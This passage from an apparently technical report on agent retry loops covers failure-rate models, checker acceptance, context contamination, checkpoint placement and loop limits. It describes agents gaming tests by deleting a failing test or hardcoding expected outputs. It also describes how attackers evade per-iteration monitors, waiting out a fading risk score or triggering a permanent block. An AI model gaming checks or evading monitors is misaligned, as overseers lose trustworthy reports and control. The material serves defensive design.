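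Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which is close to the prediction given how noisy the data are.

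In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. It gives the chance of success at length *t* as exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during the task if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

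The constant-rate and Weibull curves differ substantially for very short and very long tasks. For a task ten times as long as an agent's half-life, a constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives 6%. For a task one tenth as long as the half-life, the constant rate gives 93% and the Weibull curve 84%. The data don't determine which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for seven others. According to Ord, the task length for 99% success under the Weibull curve is one twentieth of the length under METR's curve.

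*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length isn't enough to tell whether the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type that seems to show a falling rate could also come from tasks in which the rate is constant or rising. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them makes the rate seem to fall, just as mixing safe and risky requests did above. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

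Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. Both succeeding more often than that points to a rising rate. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older release, all five leading models showed evidence of a rising rate when the two runs came from different batches, which avoids errors shared within a batch. In the newer release, this comparison was possible for five leading models, and three showed evidence of a rising rate. None of the ten leading models in the newer release showed such evidence when Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

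These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, including that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues. Even if the results hold, they may arise because errors compound as a task goes on, or because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The work is a preprint by a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that the author checked the proofs and results.

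None of these studies measured harm, and none compared an agent's fifth attempt at a task with its first. They don't give a developer a value for *e* or a reason to assume that it falls. To find out how the risk changes in a particular loop, the developer can run a set of requests through it in a test environment, many times each, and compare the iterations separately for each request. Pooling the requests would again make the risk appear to fall even if it didn't.

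### Retrying until a checker accepts

The risk in the repair loop is the chance that it ends with a wrong result. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, and the checker always accepts correct work but also accepts 10% of wrong work. On each attempt, the checker then has a 30% chance of accepting a correct result, a 7% chance of accepting a wrong one and a 63% chance of rejecting the attempt.

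A second attempt happens in 63% of runs and a third in 0.63², or about 40%. Over three attempts, the chance of accepting a wrong result is 7% × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63²), or 14.2%. Without a limit on attempts, it rises to 0.07 / (1 − 0.63), or 18.9%. The chance of accepting a correct result rises too, from 30% to 60.8% after three attempts and 81.1% without a limit.

However, 18.9% of accepted results are wrong no matter how many retries are allowed, because every attempt adds correct and wrong results in the same ratio, 30 to 7. More retries only reduce the number of runs that end without a result. The share of accepted results that are wrong falls only if the agent makes fewer mistakes or the checker misses fewer of them. Halving the checker's miss rate to 5% would cut that share to 10.4%.

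If the checker also rejected 20% of correct results, the wrong share would rise to 22.6%, because each false rejection gives the agent another chance to submit a wrong result.

The wrong share does rise when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are as above, and the agent has only a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of the others. The table shows the effect of allowing more attempts.

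| Attempts allowed | Wrong result accepted, easier tasks | Wrong result accepted, harder tasks | Wrong share of all accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 24.6% | 34% |
| 10 | 18.7% | 51.8% | 40% |
| No limit | 18.9% | 65.5% | 42% |

The harder tasks supply only 28% of the results accepted on the first attempt, because the checker rejects most attempts at them. With unlimited retries, they supply half of all accepted results, and about two thirds of their accepted results are wrong. In this mix, the share of accepted results that are wrong therefore rises from 32% on the first attempt to 59% on the tenth, so a request for approval should state how many attempts came before the accepted one.

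The calculation assumes that each attempt is new and that the checker judges it afresh. If the agent resubmits the same wrong fix, a deterministic test that rejected it once will reject it every time, but a person or a model may judge it differently from one submission to the next. If each review of the unchanged fix has an independent 10% chance of approving it, the fix is more likely than not to be approved by the seventh submission.

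### When the agent learns from rejections

An agent usually receives a reason for each rejection, such as the name of a failed test. It can use the reason to correct the work, which raises the chance of a correct attempt. It can also learn what the checker looks for and satisfy the check without correcting the work, which raises the miss rate. For example, the maintenance agent could delete a failing test, or write a fix that returns the expected value only for the input in the test.

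The table continues the easier-tasks example, with three attempts. In one case, feedback raises the chance of a correct attempt from 30% to 50% and then 70%. In the other, it raises the miss rate from 10% to 20% and then 40%.

| Effect of the feedback | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Wrong share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 14.2% | 18.9% |
| The work improves | 81.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
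| The agent learns to pass the check | 59.5% | 25.7% | 30.2% |

In the last two cases, the loop ends with an accepted result 92% and 85% of the time, compared with 75% without feedback. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising acceptance rate whether the work is improving. They can tell by running a second set of tests, provided the agent never sees these tests or their results. If the share of fixes that pass the visible tests rises from attempt to attempt but the share that pass the hidden tests does not, the agent is learning to pass the visible tests rather than to write better fixes.

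### Several retried steps in a row

Many workflows repeat this loop at every step and pass each accepted result on to the next. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a chain mathematically. At each step, the model generates candidates until a checker accepts one, which becomes the input to the next step. If the checker rejects all *R* candidates allowed at a step, the whole task stops.

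The checker rejects a candidate with probability *ρ*, and a share *α* of the candidates it accepts are wrong. A step fails if the checker rejects all *R* allowed attempts or accepts a wrong result, so its chance of failure is *ρ*ᴿ + (1 − *ρ*ᴿ) × *α*. Raising *R* reduces *ρ*ᴿ but does not change *α*. In the easier-tasks example, *ρ* is 63% and *α* is 18.9%, so a step with three attempts has a 39.2% chance of failure.

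If *ρ* and *α* are upper limits that hold at every step as long as all earlier results are correct, then a chain of *N* steps finishes with every result correct at least [(1 − *ρ*ᴿ)(1 − *α*)]ᴺ of the time. Even with unlimited retries, this guarantee can't exceed (1 − *α*)ᴺ, which is 35% for five steps when *α* is 18.9%. Guaranteeing 95% reliability over 100 steps requires an *α* below about 0.05%, or one wrong result in every 1,950 accepted.

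The average number of attempts can be much lower than the cap allows. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a chain has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each, so the cap allows 1,200 attempts in total. The checker rejects half of all candidates, and at most 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. The chain takes fewer than 200 attempts on average and finishes correctly more than 95.6% of the time.

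The analysis assumes that attempts at a step are independent and have the same chances of each outcome, so it does not cover agents that learn from feedback. It also gives a worst-case guarantee that ignores later steps that repair an earlier mistake. A workflow whose final step can catch such mistakes may be safer than the formula indicates.

The experiments in the same work show how much the benefit of retrying varies between tasks, though they don't test these guarantees. The researchers gave eight models 50 arithmetic problems of each type and up to 32 attempts at each. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of the problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none.

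A larger model solved 14% of the six-digit multiplication problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If all 50 problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 99%. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. In a real loop, a checker would have to recognize the correct attempt, possibly after rejecting dozens of wrong ones.

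### Failed attempts left in the context

When an attempt fails, an agent usually keeps a record of it in the context, the text that the model reads before its next action. The record can contain a useful error message, but it can also mislead the agent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models the second effect by assuming that an attempt consists of *T* tool calls that must all succeed. In the first attempt, each call fails with probability *ε*₀. After a failed attempt, the context is contaminated and each call fails with a higher probability, *ε*₁.

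The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability *p*₀ = (1 − *ε*₀)ᵀ, and each later one with the lower probability *p*₁ = (1 − *ε*₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹. If the agent clears the context before each retry, every attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀, and the chance rises to 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᴷ. Yang concludes that clearing the context always helps. This follows from the model's assumptions that contamination raises the error rate and that clearing the context removes the contamination.

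The main test uses published results from Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If its attempts had been independent and all problems equally hard, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to contamination and calculates that *p*₁, the chance that a retry succeeds, is 11.3%. Assuming eight tool calls per attempt, each call is 7.1 times as likely to fail after a failed attempt as before it.

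The model's close fit, with an error below 0.001, was certain in advance because the preprint calculated *p*₁ from the same 81.2% that the model then reproduces. The preprint nevertheless presents the fit as validation. Differences in difficulty between problems would explain the result equally well. If 18.8% of the problems were impossible for the agent and it solved each of the others about 94% of the time, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination.

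The preprint's other data make this alternative more plausible. Two coding agents that started every attempt with a fresh context fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts. USEagent solved 49.5% of problems within five attempts when the formula predicted 86.7%, and OpenHands solved 44.1% instead of 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty and treats them as a separate problem, but task difficulty presumably affected Verdent as well. The preprint's simulations can't show which explanation is right, because they generate their data from the model itself.

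Yang also gives a formula for the best number of tool calls per attempt when the total number of calls is fixed. Developers shouldn't use it, because under the preprint's own success formula, the shortest attempt is always best. In the model, a longer attempt is less likely to succeed and leaves room for fewer retries.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied contamination more directly by changing the context of six small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and observing what they did next. Recording a failed call and its error message in the context made the models more likely to repeat the call. When they had four possible actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Gumaan compared the error message with a neutral acknowledgment and attributed 83% of the effect to having the call's text in the context, because the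 models tended to copy it. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help.

Clearing the context didn't help either. The success rate stayed the same, and exact repetitions became 2.6 times as common. A model that always writes its most likely output will repeat its mistake if it starts from the same context, so a fresh start only helps if it adds some randomness or new information. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong was the most effective change to the context. It removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repetitions.

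Larger models can have the opposite problem. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on several kinds of errors. An agent should repeat the same request after a temporary server failure, correct the request if a value is missing, and stop and tell the user if permission is denied. When they received an ordinary message about a temporary failure, five of six mid-sized models repeated the request in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

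The researchers then added a note describing the failure and the right kind of response. When they also deleted the failed call from the context, Llama models became much worse at stopping when they should. Keeping the call and putting the note in a new message avoided this problem, although it wasn't the best arrangement for every model. On one benchmark, this arrangement raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

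So no single way of handling the context is best for all agents. The experiments do support telling the agent what kind of error occurred instead of only returning it to the state before the error. The experiments used open models that are weaker than the leading agents of late 2026, so developers should compare the options on their own workflow. The harm from a repeated call also depends on what the call does. Repeating a search wastes time, but an agent that retries a payment after a timeout can pay twice if the first payment went through.

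### Harm that a retry cannot undo

Yeon and colleagues also tested whether retries help an agent recover from choosing the wrong tool. After each wrong choice, the model received simulated feedback, such as a permission error or an irrelevant result. The table shows the highest success rates consistent with the results at 95% confidence, for two ways of misleading the model.

| Retries allowed | Tools that look more official than the right one | Many near-copies that crowd out the right one |
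|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| One | 57% | 61% |
| One, with the failed tool removed from the list | 63% | 67% |
| Two, with the feedback added to the context | 70% | 73% |

Retries helped, but much less than independent attempts would have. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, one retry would raise the success rate to 75% and two would raise it to 87.5%. The model evidently found some requests hard every time. Removing the failed tool nearly doubled the benefit of a single retry, perhaps because it prevented the model from making the same choice again. The last row changes both the number of retries and the information in the context, so we can't tell which mattered.

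For a consequential action, Yeon and colleagues count the whole run as a failure if any choice is unsafe. If the first call exposes a password or deletes a record, a correct second call doesn't undo the harm. Retries can't lower the risk from the first attempt, and each retry that could do harm adds to the run's total risk.

Suppose an agent chooses the right tool 50% of the time, a wrong but harmless one 45% of the time, and a harmful one 5% of the time. It retries after harmless mistakes, and harm ends the run. With one attempt, it succeeds in 50% of runs and does harm in 5%. With up to three attempts, it succeeds in 83% and does harm in 8%. With unlimited retries, it succeeds in 91% and does harm in 9%. The risk of harm nearly doubles, and a developer who tracked only the success rate would miss this.

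## Retry loops: where to put checkpoints and limits

A developer can put a checkpoint before a loop starts, on every iteration, every few iterations, or when the loop exits. A condition such as reaching a spending cap can also trigger one. The right choice depends mainly on whether an iteration can cause irreversible harm, which is true of the maintenance agent's database loop but not its repair loop.

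The table compares the five positions for the database loop, assuming that each attempt has a one-in-four chance of success and that reviewers approve everything they see.

| Position of the checkpoint | Reviews per 1,000 requests | Attempts with no review directly before them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 100 | 300 |
| Before every attempt | 400 | 0 |
| Before attempts 1, 3, 5 and so on | 229 | 171 |
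| On exit | 100 | 400 |
| Once, after three failed attempts | 42 | 358 |

A review on exit doesn't protect the database, because every attempt has already happened by then. For the repair loop, it is the best of the five, because the exit leads straight to publishing. If 40% of tests fail, reviewing every version of each fix would take 500 reviews per 1,000 requests, while reviewing on exit would take 300, because it skips the 200 versions that fail their tests.

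Loops often have more than one exit, and a checkpoint on one doesn't cover the rest. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares three arrangements of coding agents. In two of them, a run can end at an approval gate, when it uses up a fixed review budget, or when the agent reports that it has finished. In the third, only the gate ends the run. If a consequential action followed the loop, the first two arrangements would also need checkpoints on the other exits, though a run that never ended wouldn't reach a checkpoint on any exit.

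### Covering every cycle

A cycle is a route that leads from a step back to itself. A checkpoint before the call to the database sub-workflow provides path coverage, but the retry cycle doesn't pass through it, so 300 of the 400 attempts follow a failed attempt with no review in between. To prevent this, the workflow also needs cycle coverage, meaning that every cycle containing a consequential action passes through a checkpoint.

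The search for unguarded routes needs only a small change to find loops without checkpoints. With the checkpoints deleted, the program follows the arrows that leave a consequential action. If it arrives back at the same action, that action can repeat without review.

A workflow can also have cycle coverage without path coverage, so the developer has to run both searches. Suppose the database loop alternates between checking the tables and applying the change, with a checkpoint at the table check. Every repetition passes the checkpoint. But if the developer then adds an arrow that sends resumed runs straight to applying the change, the first change after resuming goes ahead without review.

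Graph theorists call a set of steps that touches every cycle a feedback vertex set. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Workflows drawn by a person are usually small enough for a program to try every combination of steps, since 20 steps have only about one million combinations. The problem is also easier when each loop has a single entry step. Every cycle then contains one of these entry steps, so checkpoints there cover all the cycles. Fewer checkpoints may be enough if loops are nested, and fast methods exist for finding the smallest set when every loop has a single entry step.

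A cycle needs a checkpoint only if it contains a consequential action, so the repair loop does not need one. Placing a checkpoint directly before every consequential action provides path coverage and cycle coverage without any calculation. The calculation is useful when a loop contains several such actions. For example, if each iteration changes a supplier's record, sends a payment and emails a receipt, one checkpoint near the start of the iteration can cover all three if the agent has prepared them by then.

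### How often to review reversible work

Reviewing every iteration is wasteful when mistakes are rare and someone can undo them. Suppose an agent converts an old program to a new language in a private copy, one file per iteration, and later files build on earlier ones. A mistake in one file then spoils the files after it until a reviewer notices. Let *C* be the cost of a review, *q* the chance that an iteration introduces an error, and *L* the loss for each iteration run after an error.

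Reviewing every *k* iterations costs *C*/*k* per iteration. An error is equally likely to occur anywhere between two reviews, so on average about *k*/2 iterations follow it before the next review. The expected loss is therefore about *qLk*/2 per iteration. The total, *C*/*k* + *qLk*/2, is lowest when its two terms are equal, which gives *k* = √(2*C*/(*qL*)).

If a review takes 10 minutes, 2% of iterations introduce an error, and each spoiled iteration wastes 10 minutes, then the best interval between reviews is *k* = √(20/0.2) = 10 iterations.

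| Iterations between reviews | Review cost per iteration | Expected loss per iteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 40 | 0.25 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.25 minutes |

A rough estimate of *q* is good enough. If the developer's estimate is four times too high or too low, the interval will be half or double the best one, which raises the total by only a quarter. The formula is also an approximation. An exact calculation, which counts only the first error between two reviews, gives the lowest total at 11 iterations, but the total at 10 is almost the same.

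The formula has the same form as one that John Young published in 1974 for long-running computer programs. Young's formula balances the time spent saving a program's state against the work lost in a crash. It sets the interval between saves at √(2*SM*), where *S* is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between crashes. In the example, a review takes as much work as one iteration and an error occurs every 50 iterations, so Young's formula also gives √(2 × 1 × 50) = 10. In 2006, John Daly added corrections for programs that crash so often that saving takes up a sizable share of the time between crashes.

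The factor of one half has a different origin in the two problems. A crash is obvious at once and loses the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's mistake goes unnoticed and wastes the work done after it. The mistake is more like a silent error, which corrupts a program's data without stopping it. Researchers who study silent errors have the program verify its data before saving, since the data may already contain an error. When a check fails, the program returns to the last verified state and repeats the entire interval, including the work done before the error. If the file-converting agent did the same after every rejection, it would lose about *k* iterations instead of *k*/2, and the best interval would be √(*C*/(*qL*)), or about 7.

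All of this assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing an error at each review, some errors carry over into later intervals, and the best interval in the original example falls from 10 iterations to about 8.

### Why the interval fails for irreversible actions

The formula counts only the loss from iterations after an error, on the assumption that someone can correct the error itself quickly. Suppose each error also does irreversible damage worth 2,000 minutes. At a 2% error rate, this adds 40 minutes to the expected loss per iteration, whatever the review interval. The formula therefore still gives a review every ten iterations, and the developer would be minimizing an overhead of 2 minutes per iteration while ignoring an expected loss of 40.

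Only a review before the action can prevent this damage. In the database loop, if each attempt has a 1% chance of causing 2,000 units of damage and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful attempts, reviewing an attempt before it runs prevents an average of 16 units of loss. At a cost of one unit per review, the developer should have every attempt reviewed.

The alternative is to make the action reversible. If the agent tries the change on a copy of the database until it works, the failed attempts do no lasting damage. The developer can then use a review interval for the attempts on the copy and put one checkpoint before the change to the live database, provided each approval allows only one live attempt.

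### Checkpoints that depend on a trigger

The usual triggers are that a run has spent too much money, reached a limit on time or iterations, or stopped making progress.

Spending is the easiest of these to measure. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on coordinating software agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, slower execution at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent used about $15 worth of tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for, before anyone detected it. The paper estimates that ten or more agents running in parallel could exceed $100 per hour. A developer could turn the 80% warning into a checkpoint, so that a person decides what to do while there is still enough budget to finish or clean up. A hard stop in the middle of a database change could leave it half applied, so the limit should take effect between attempts.

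A slow loop can stay under a token cap for a long time. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately started a conversation between two agents that lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, the budget that *SPOQ* recommends for one standard task (50,000 input and 10,000 output). A limit on elapsed time or the number of messages would have stopped it much sooner.

The same conversation shows why progress is hard to measure. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work and wrote instructions for using it, so a trigger that looked for repeated messages might not have fired. According to *AgentLoop* (2026), many stopping rules depend on steps or budgets and can't distinguish between no change, missing information, and information the agent has but hasn't used yet. Where possible, a developer should measure progress on the task itself. In the repair loop, the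 measure could be the number of tests that still fail, as long as the agent can't delete or change the tests.

A trigger doesn't provide cycle coverage, because iterations before it fires go unreviewed. If each database attempt has an independent 1% chance of doing harm, a checkpoint after three failures leaves a risk of about 3% from those three attempts. Triggers work best alongside the regular checkpoints, or alone in loops like the repair loop, where an iteration can waste money but do no other damage.

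A run that reaches the retry limit needs a different exit from a successful run, leading either to an error or to a checkpoint. Otherwise, the workflow could publish an unfinished fix. A reviewer who lets the run continue should grant a fixed number of further iterations instead of removing the limit.

### A limit has to cover the whole repeated route

A limit on one loop doesn't limit a larger loop around it. Suppose the repair loop allows five attempts at passing the tests, and a second model then judges the fix. If each rejection restarts the repair loop with five new attempts, the run can continue forever because nothing limits the number of rejections. If both loops have limits, the maximum number of attempts is the product of the two.

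*When Agents Do Not Stop* uses this distinction to search for unlimited loops in agent software. Its tool, IAL-Scan, looks for repeated routes that can keep calling a model or a tool, or adding to the agent's history. It then checks whether an effective limit covers the whole route. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it.

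In one of the confirmed cases, the open-source project bisheng calls a model for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, and adds each request to the message history. The code has a command to leave a loop, but it ends only an inner loop over the requested tools, so the outer loop continues. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by asking the model for "a real output" and trying again, without a cap on the number of tries.

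A developer can also write a limit that never takes effect. Chen and colleagues found a project in which the counter for a sub-agent's failures kept resetting, so it could never reach the cap. In another, the code that checked the number of steps could never run. The maintainers have fixed both bugs.

These cases suggest putting the counter at a step that every cycle passes through, and keeping it where nothing inside the loop can reset it. Ordinary code, rather than an instruction to the model, should enforce the limit. A cap on the whole run's time or spending covers every cycle, including any the developer has overlooked, but only if it also counts what sub-workflows and other agents use.

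### How common unlimited loops are

*When Agents Do Not Stop* reports the results of running IAL-Scan on 6,549 public GitHub repositories with at least one star. Each contained a Python agent application built with at least one of eight frameworks. The tool found 340 suspicious loops in 264 projects, and a language model then discarded all but 74. Two authors reviewed these independently and, after settling their disagreements, confirmed 68 unlimited loops in 47 projects. The other six had effective limits that the tool didn't detect.

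Of the 68 confirmed cases, 17 involved retries without a cap, 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved conversations between agents with no turn limit. The expected damage in 65 of the 68 was high costs and an overloaded model service. The study has no impact category for harmful actions such as repeated payments, so it doesn't show how many of these loops contain a consequential action.

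The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but this is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because the study didn't check a random sample of the 6,285 repositories in which IAL-Scan had found nothing suspicious. The researchers looked for missed cases with two other detectors, but ran them only on the 264 projects that IAL-Scan had flagged. They reviewed the additional alerts and found seven more unlimited loops. In three runs on the same candidates, the language model used for filtering kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases.

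The true share among these repositories could therefore be well above 0.7%, and the share among agents in commercial use could be higher or lower than that. Public repositories include many small projects that may never have had a user, while companies may have added limits in private code or in the systems that run their agents. The confirmation also covers only the code, and the study didn't measure how often any of these loops ran out of control. A loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools may end normally nearly every time.

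### The $47,000 loop

The best-known example of a runaway loop is the $47,000 incident that Chen and colleagues use to motivate their analyzer. They cite a later blog post, not the original account. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company developing a platform for running agents. According to this account, GetOnStack had four agents that researched market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange continued for 11 days before anyone noticed.

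The published weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 total $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 of the $47,000 unexplained. The $47,000 is also described as the cost over four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a single run that lasted 11 days. ZenML warns that the account is promotional, since GetOnStack was selling a remedy for this kind of failure, and that ordinary engineering practices could have addressed many of the problems. The incident is best treated as a company's own report that nobody has independently confirmed.

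If the weekly costs are right, the system averaged about $18 per day in the first week and about $127 in the second. A cap of $100 per day would therefore have left ample room for normal use and stopped the system no later than the second week.

### What a loop has to remember

A loop must carry some information, such as counters, from one iteration to the next. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies what else it must keep when an attacker is trying to misuse it. Many agents now work through a stream of tasks without supervision, and each task is one iteration. Common safeguards assess each iteration separately and then reset, while the agent's memory and the attacker's progress carry over.

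The first result is that a monitor cannot distinguish an attack from harmless work if what it observes across the entire run is statistically identical in both cases. An attacker might achieve this by spreading a harmful plan over several iterations. The monitor would then raise an alarm equally often either way, so catching 90% of such attacks would mean stopping 90% of harmless runs. Using a more capable model as the monitor or keeping a longer record of the same observations would not help.

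This follows almost directly from the assumption that the observations are identical, which may not hold for real attacks. It is still useful for deciding what to show a reviewer, because only a different kind of evidence can help, such as where a task came from, who authorized it and when, and whether a reviewer has rejected the same work before. If these records always differ between attacks and harmless work, a simple check can separate the two perfectly, but it prevents harm only if it happens before the action.

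Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, a system that keeps records of this kind. In 1,000 simulated attacks visible only in such records, 0.1% succeeded against the full system and between 88.4% and 97.6% succeeded against the alternatives. The full system still completed 96.9% of the target tasks in matching runs without an attack. However, the researchers designed each type of attack to break a particular rule that LoopHarness enforces. The result shows that the rules work when the system has the evidence to apply them, but not how well it would handle attacks that break none of them.

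### Why a fading risk score is not enough

Wu and colleagues show that if a risk score carries over between iterations but decays, an attacker can wait for it to fall. The system blocks sensitive actions while the score is at or above a threshold *θ*. If suspicious evidence raises the score to *ρ* and each iteration multiplies it by *γ*, the score after *k* iterations without further suspicious evidence is *ργ*ᵏ, and the system stops blocking once this falls below *θ*. The number of iterations this takes doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a long run gives the attacker plenty of time.

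To test this, the researchers set *ρ* to 0.8, *θ* to 0.5 and *γ* to 0.7. The score is 0.56 after one quiet iteration, which still blocks the action, and drops to 0.39 after two, which is low enough to allow it. They compared three ways of handling the score, keeping everything else the same. Each figure in the table comes from 200 simulated attacks.

| What happens to the risk score | Attacks that succeeded after 1 quiet iteration | After 2 | After 4 |
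|---|---|---|---|
| It resets on every iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| It fades by 30% per iteration | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| It stays on a permanent record | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In matching runs without an attack, the agent completed 95.5% to 97.5% of the target tasks under all three methods. The jump from 0% to 97% occurs exactly where the formula predicts, but the researchers chose the settings to show it. A slower fade would only move the jump to a later iteration.

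LoopHarness makes the record permanent only when a task breaks a fixed rule, for example by resubmitting rejected work without new authorization. If a model flags a task as suspicious, the score rises, but that evidence fades over time. This keeps a model's false alarm from restricting all later work, but it also lets an attacker who is flagged without breaking a rule wait for the score to fall.

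### A bound that does not grow with the number of iterations

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how many unauthorized irreversible actions to expect, however long the loop runs. The limit is *B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*, with these symbols:

- *B* is the number of suspect actions after which the system halts the loop. An action counts as suspect if it breaks a declared rule or comes with evidence of an attack.
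- *m* is the largest number of irreversible actions that can happen in one iteration, and so also between two checks of the counter.
- *δ* is the lowest probability with which a reviewing model detects an iteration that contains an unauthorized action the rules allow.

The first part, *B* + *m* − 1, covers actions that break a rule. At the last check before the halt, the counter can be no higher than *B* − 1, and at most *m* more actions can follow before the next check. This part holds even if the reviewing model is useless or works against the system. The second part, *m*/*δ*, covers actions that the rules allow but the operator would not have authorized. If the model catches each such iteration with probability *δ* and then halts the loop, the loop runs at most 1/*δ* such iterations on average, each with up to *m* actions.

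With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8 actions. If *δ* is 0.1, the limit rises to 24. The researchers could not measure *δ* directly. When they attacked their own system in 18 ways, it responded to at least 51% of the attempts under each, but this rate covers a broader set of events than *δ*. Even in the best case, with all three values at 1, the formula allows two unauthorized actions. That may be acceptable for small refunds, but not for deleting a database, so the limit doesn't replace a checkpoint before each consequential action.

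The proof depends on the counter never going down, so LoopHarness does not change the counters when it restores an earlier version of the agent's memory. Other workflows need the same precaution. If the counter is part of the saved state, resuming from an older copy gives the agent back attempts it has already used.

In a separate test on tasks set aside for evaluation, the researchers measured how failures accumulate with only the per-iteration safeguards active. Attacks succeeded in 2.9% of runs with 5 iterations, 6.2% with 10 and 6.2% with 20. If the risk per iteration were constant, a 2.9% success rate after 5 iterations would rise to about 11% after 20. In the longest runs, every successful attack came in iteration 3 or 8, so the results don't support a constant risk. With the full system, no attack succeeded at any of the three lengths. These figures come from one round of testing with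 one combination of models.

### The cost of a record that nobody can clear

An attacker can exploit a permanent record of violations to block an agent's work. In one condition, the simulated attacker tried only to get a violation recorded, which would make the system restrict the agent for the rest of the run. No run under the full system completed all its work, while every run with only the per-iteration safeguards did. The full system also recorded no forced halts, which are supposed to alert an operator, so the work was blocked without anyone being called in.

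Wu and colleagues conclude that the system needs an explicit way to clear the record, with proof of who is clearing it and why, and that the record shouldn't expire over time. LoopHarness doesn't have one yet. A checkpoint could fill this gap by pausing the workflow when a violation blocks the database loop and showing a reviewer the violation, the earlier attempts and the next proposed change. The reviewer could then end the run or allow only that change, leaving the violation on record for everything else.

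## Nested sub-workflows

The maintenance agent's database loop is inside a sub-workflow, so a developer can put a checkpoint for the database change in the outer workflow, at the boundary between the two, or inside the sub-workflow. The choice affects what the reviewer can see and how many reviews are needed, since the agent calls the sub-workflow once but attempts the change four times on average.

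| Position of the checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may not see |
|---|---|---|
| In the outer workflow, before the call | The user's request and the three workers' results | How the sub-workflow will change its commands after a failed attempt |
| At the boundary, on entry | The exact inputs to the sub-workflow | The request and results that the outer workflow doesn't pass on |
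| Inside, before each attempt | The exact command and the errors from earlier attempts | Why the user wanted the change |
| At the boundary, on return | The result that the sub-workflow returns | Failed attempts and leftover changes that the result omits |

A checkpoint in the last position comes too late to protect the database. Of the others, a checkpoint inside the sub-workflow is usually the best protection for a consequential action, because the reviewer sees the exact command. It also covers every workflow that uses the sub-workflow. If six workflows call the same payment sub-workflow and the checkpoints are in the callers, each workflow's developer has to add one, and the developer of a seventh workflow may forget.

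The reviewer inside the sub-workflow has less context, though. A payment of $450 to a known supplier looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows the user only asked for a price. The outer workflow should therefore pass the user's original request to the sub-workflow along with the inputs. A checkpoint in the outer workflow is still useful for deciding whether to call the sub-workflow and for judging it together with the rest of the run.

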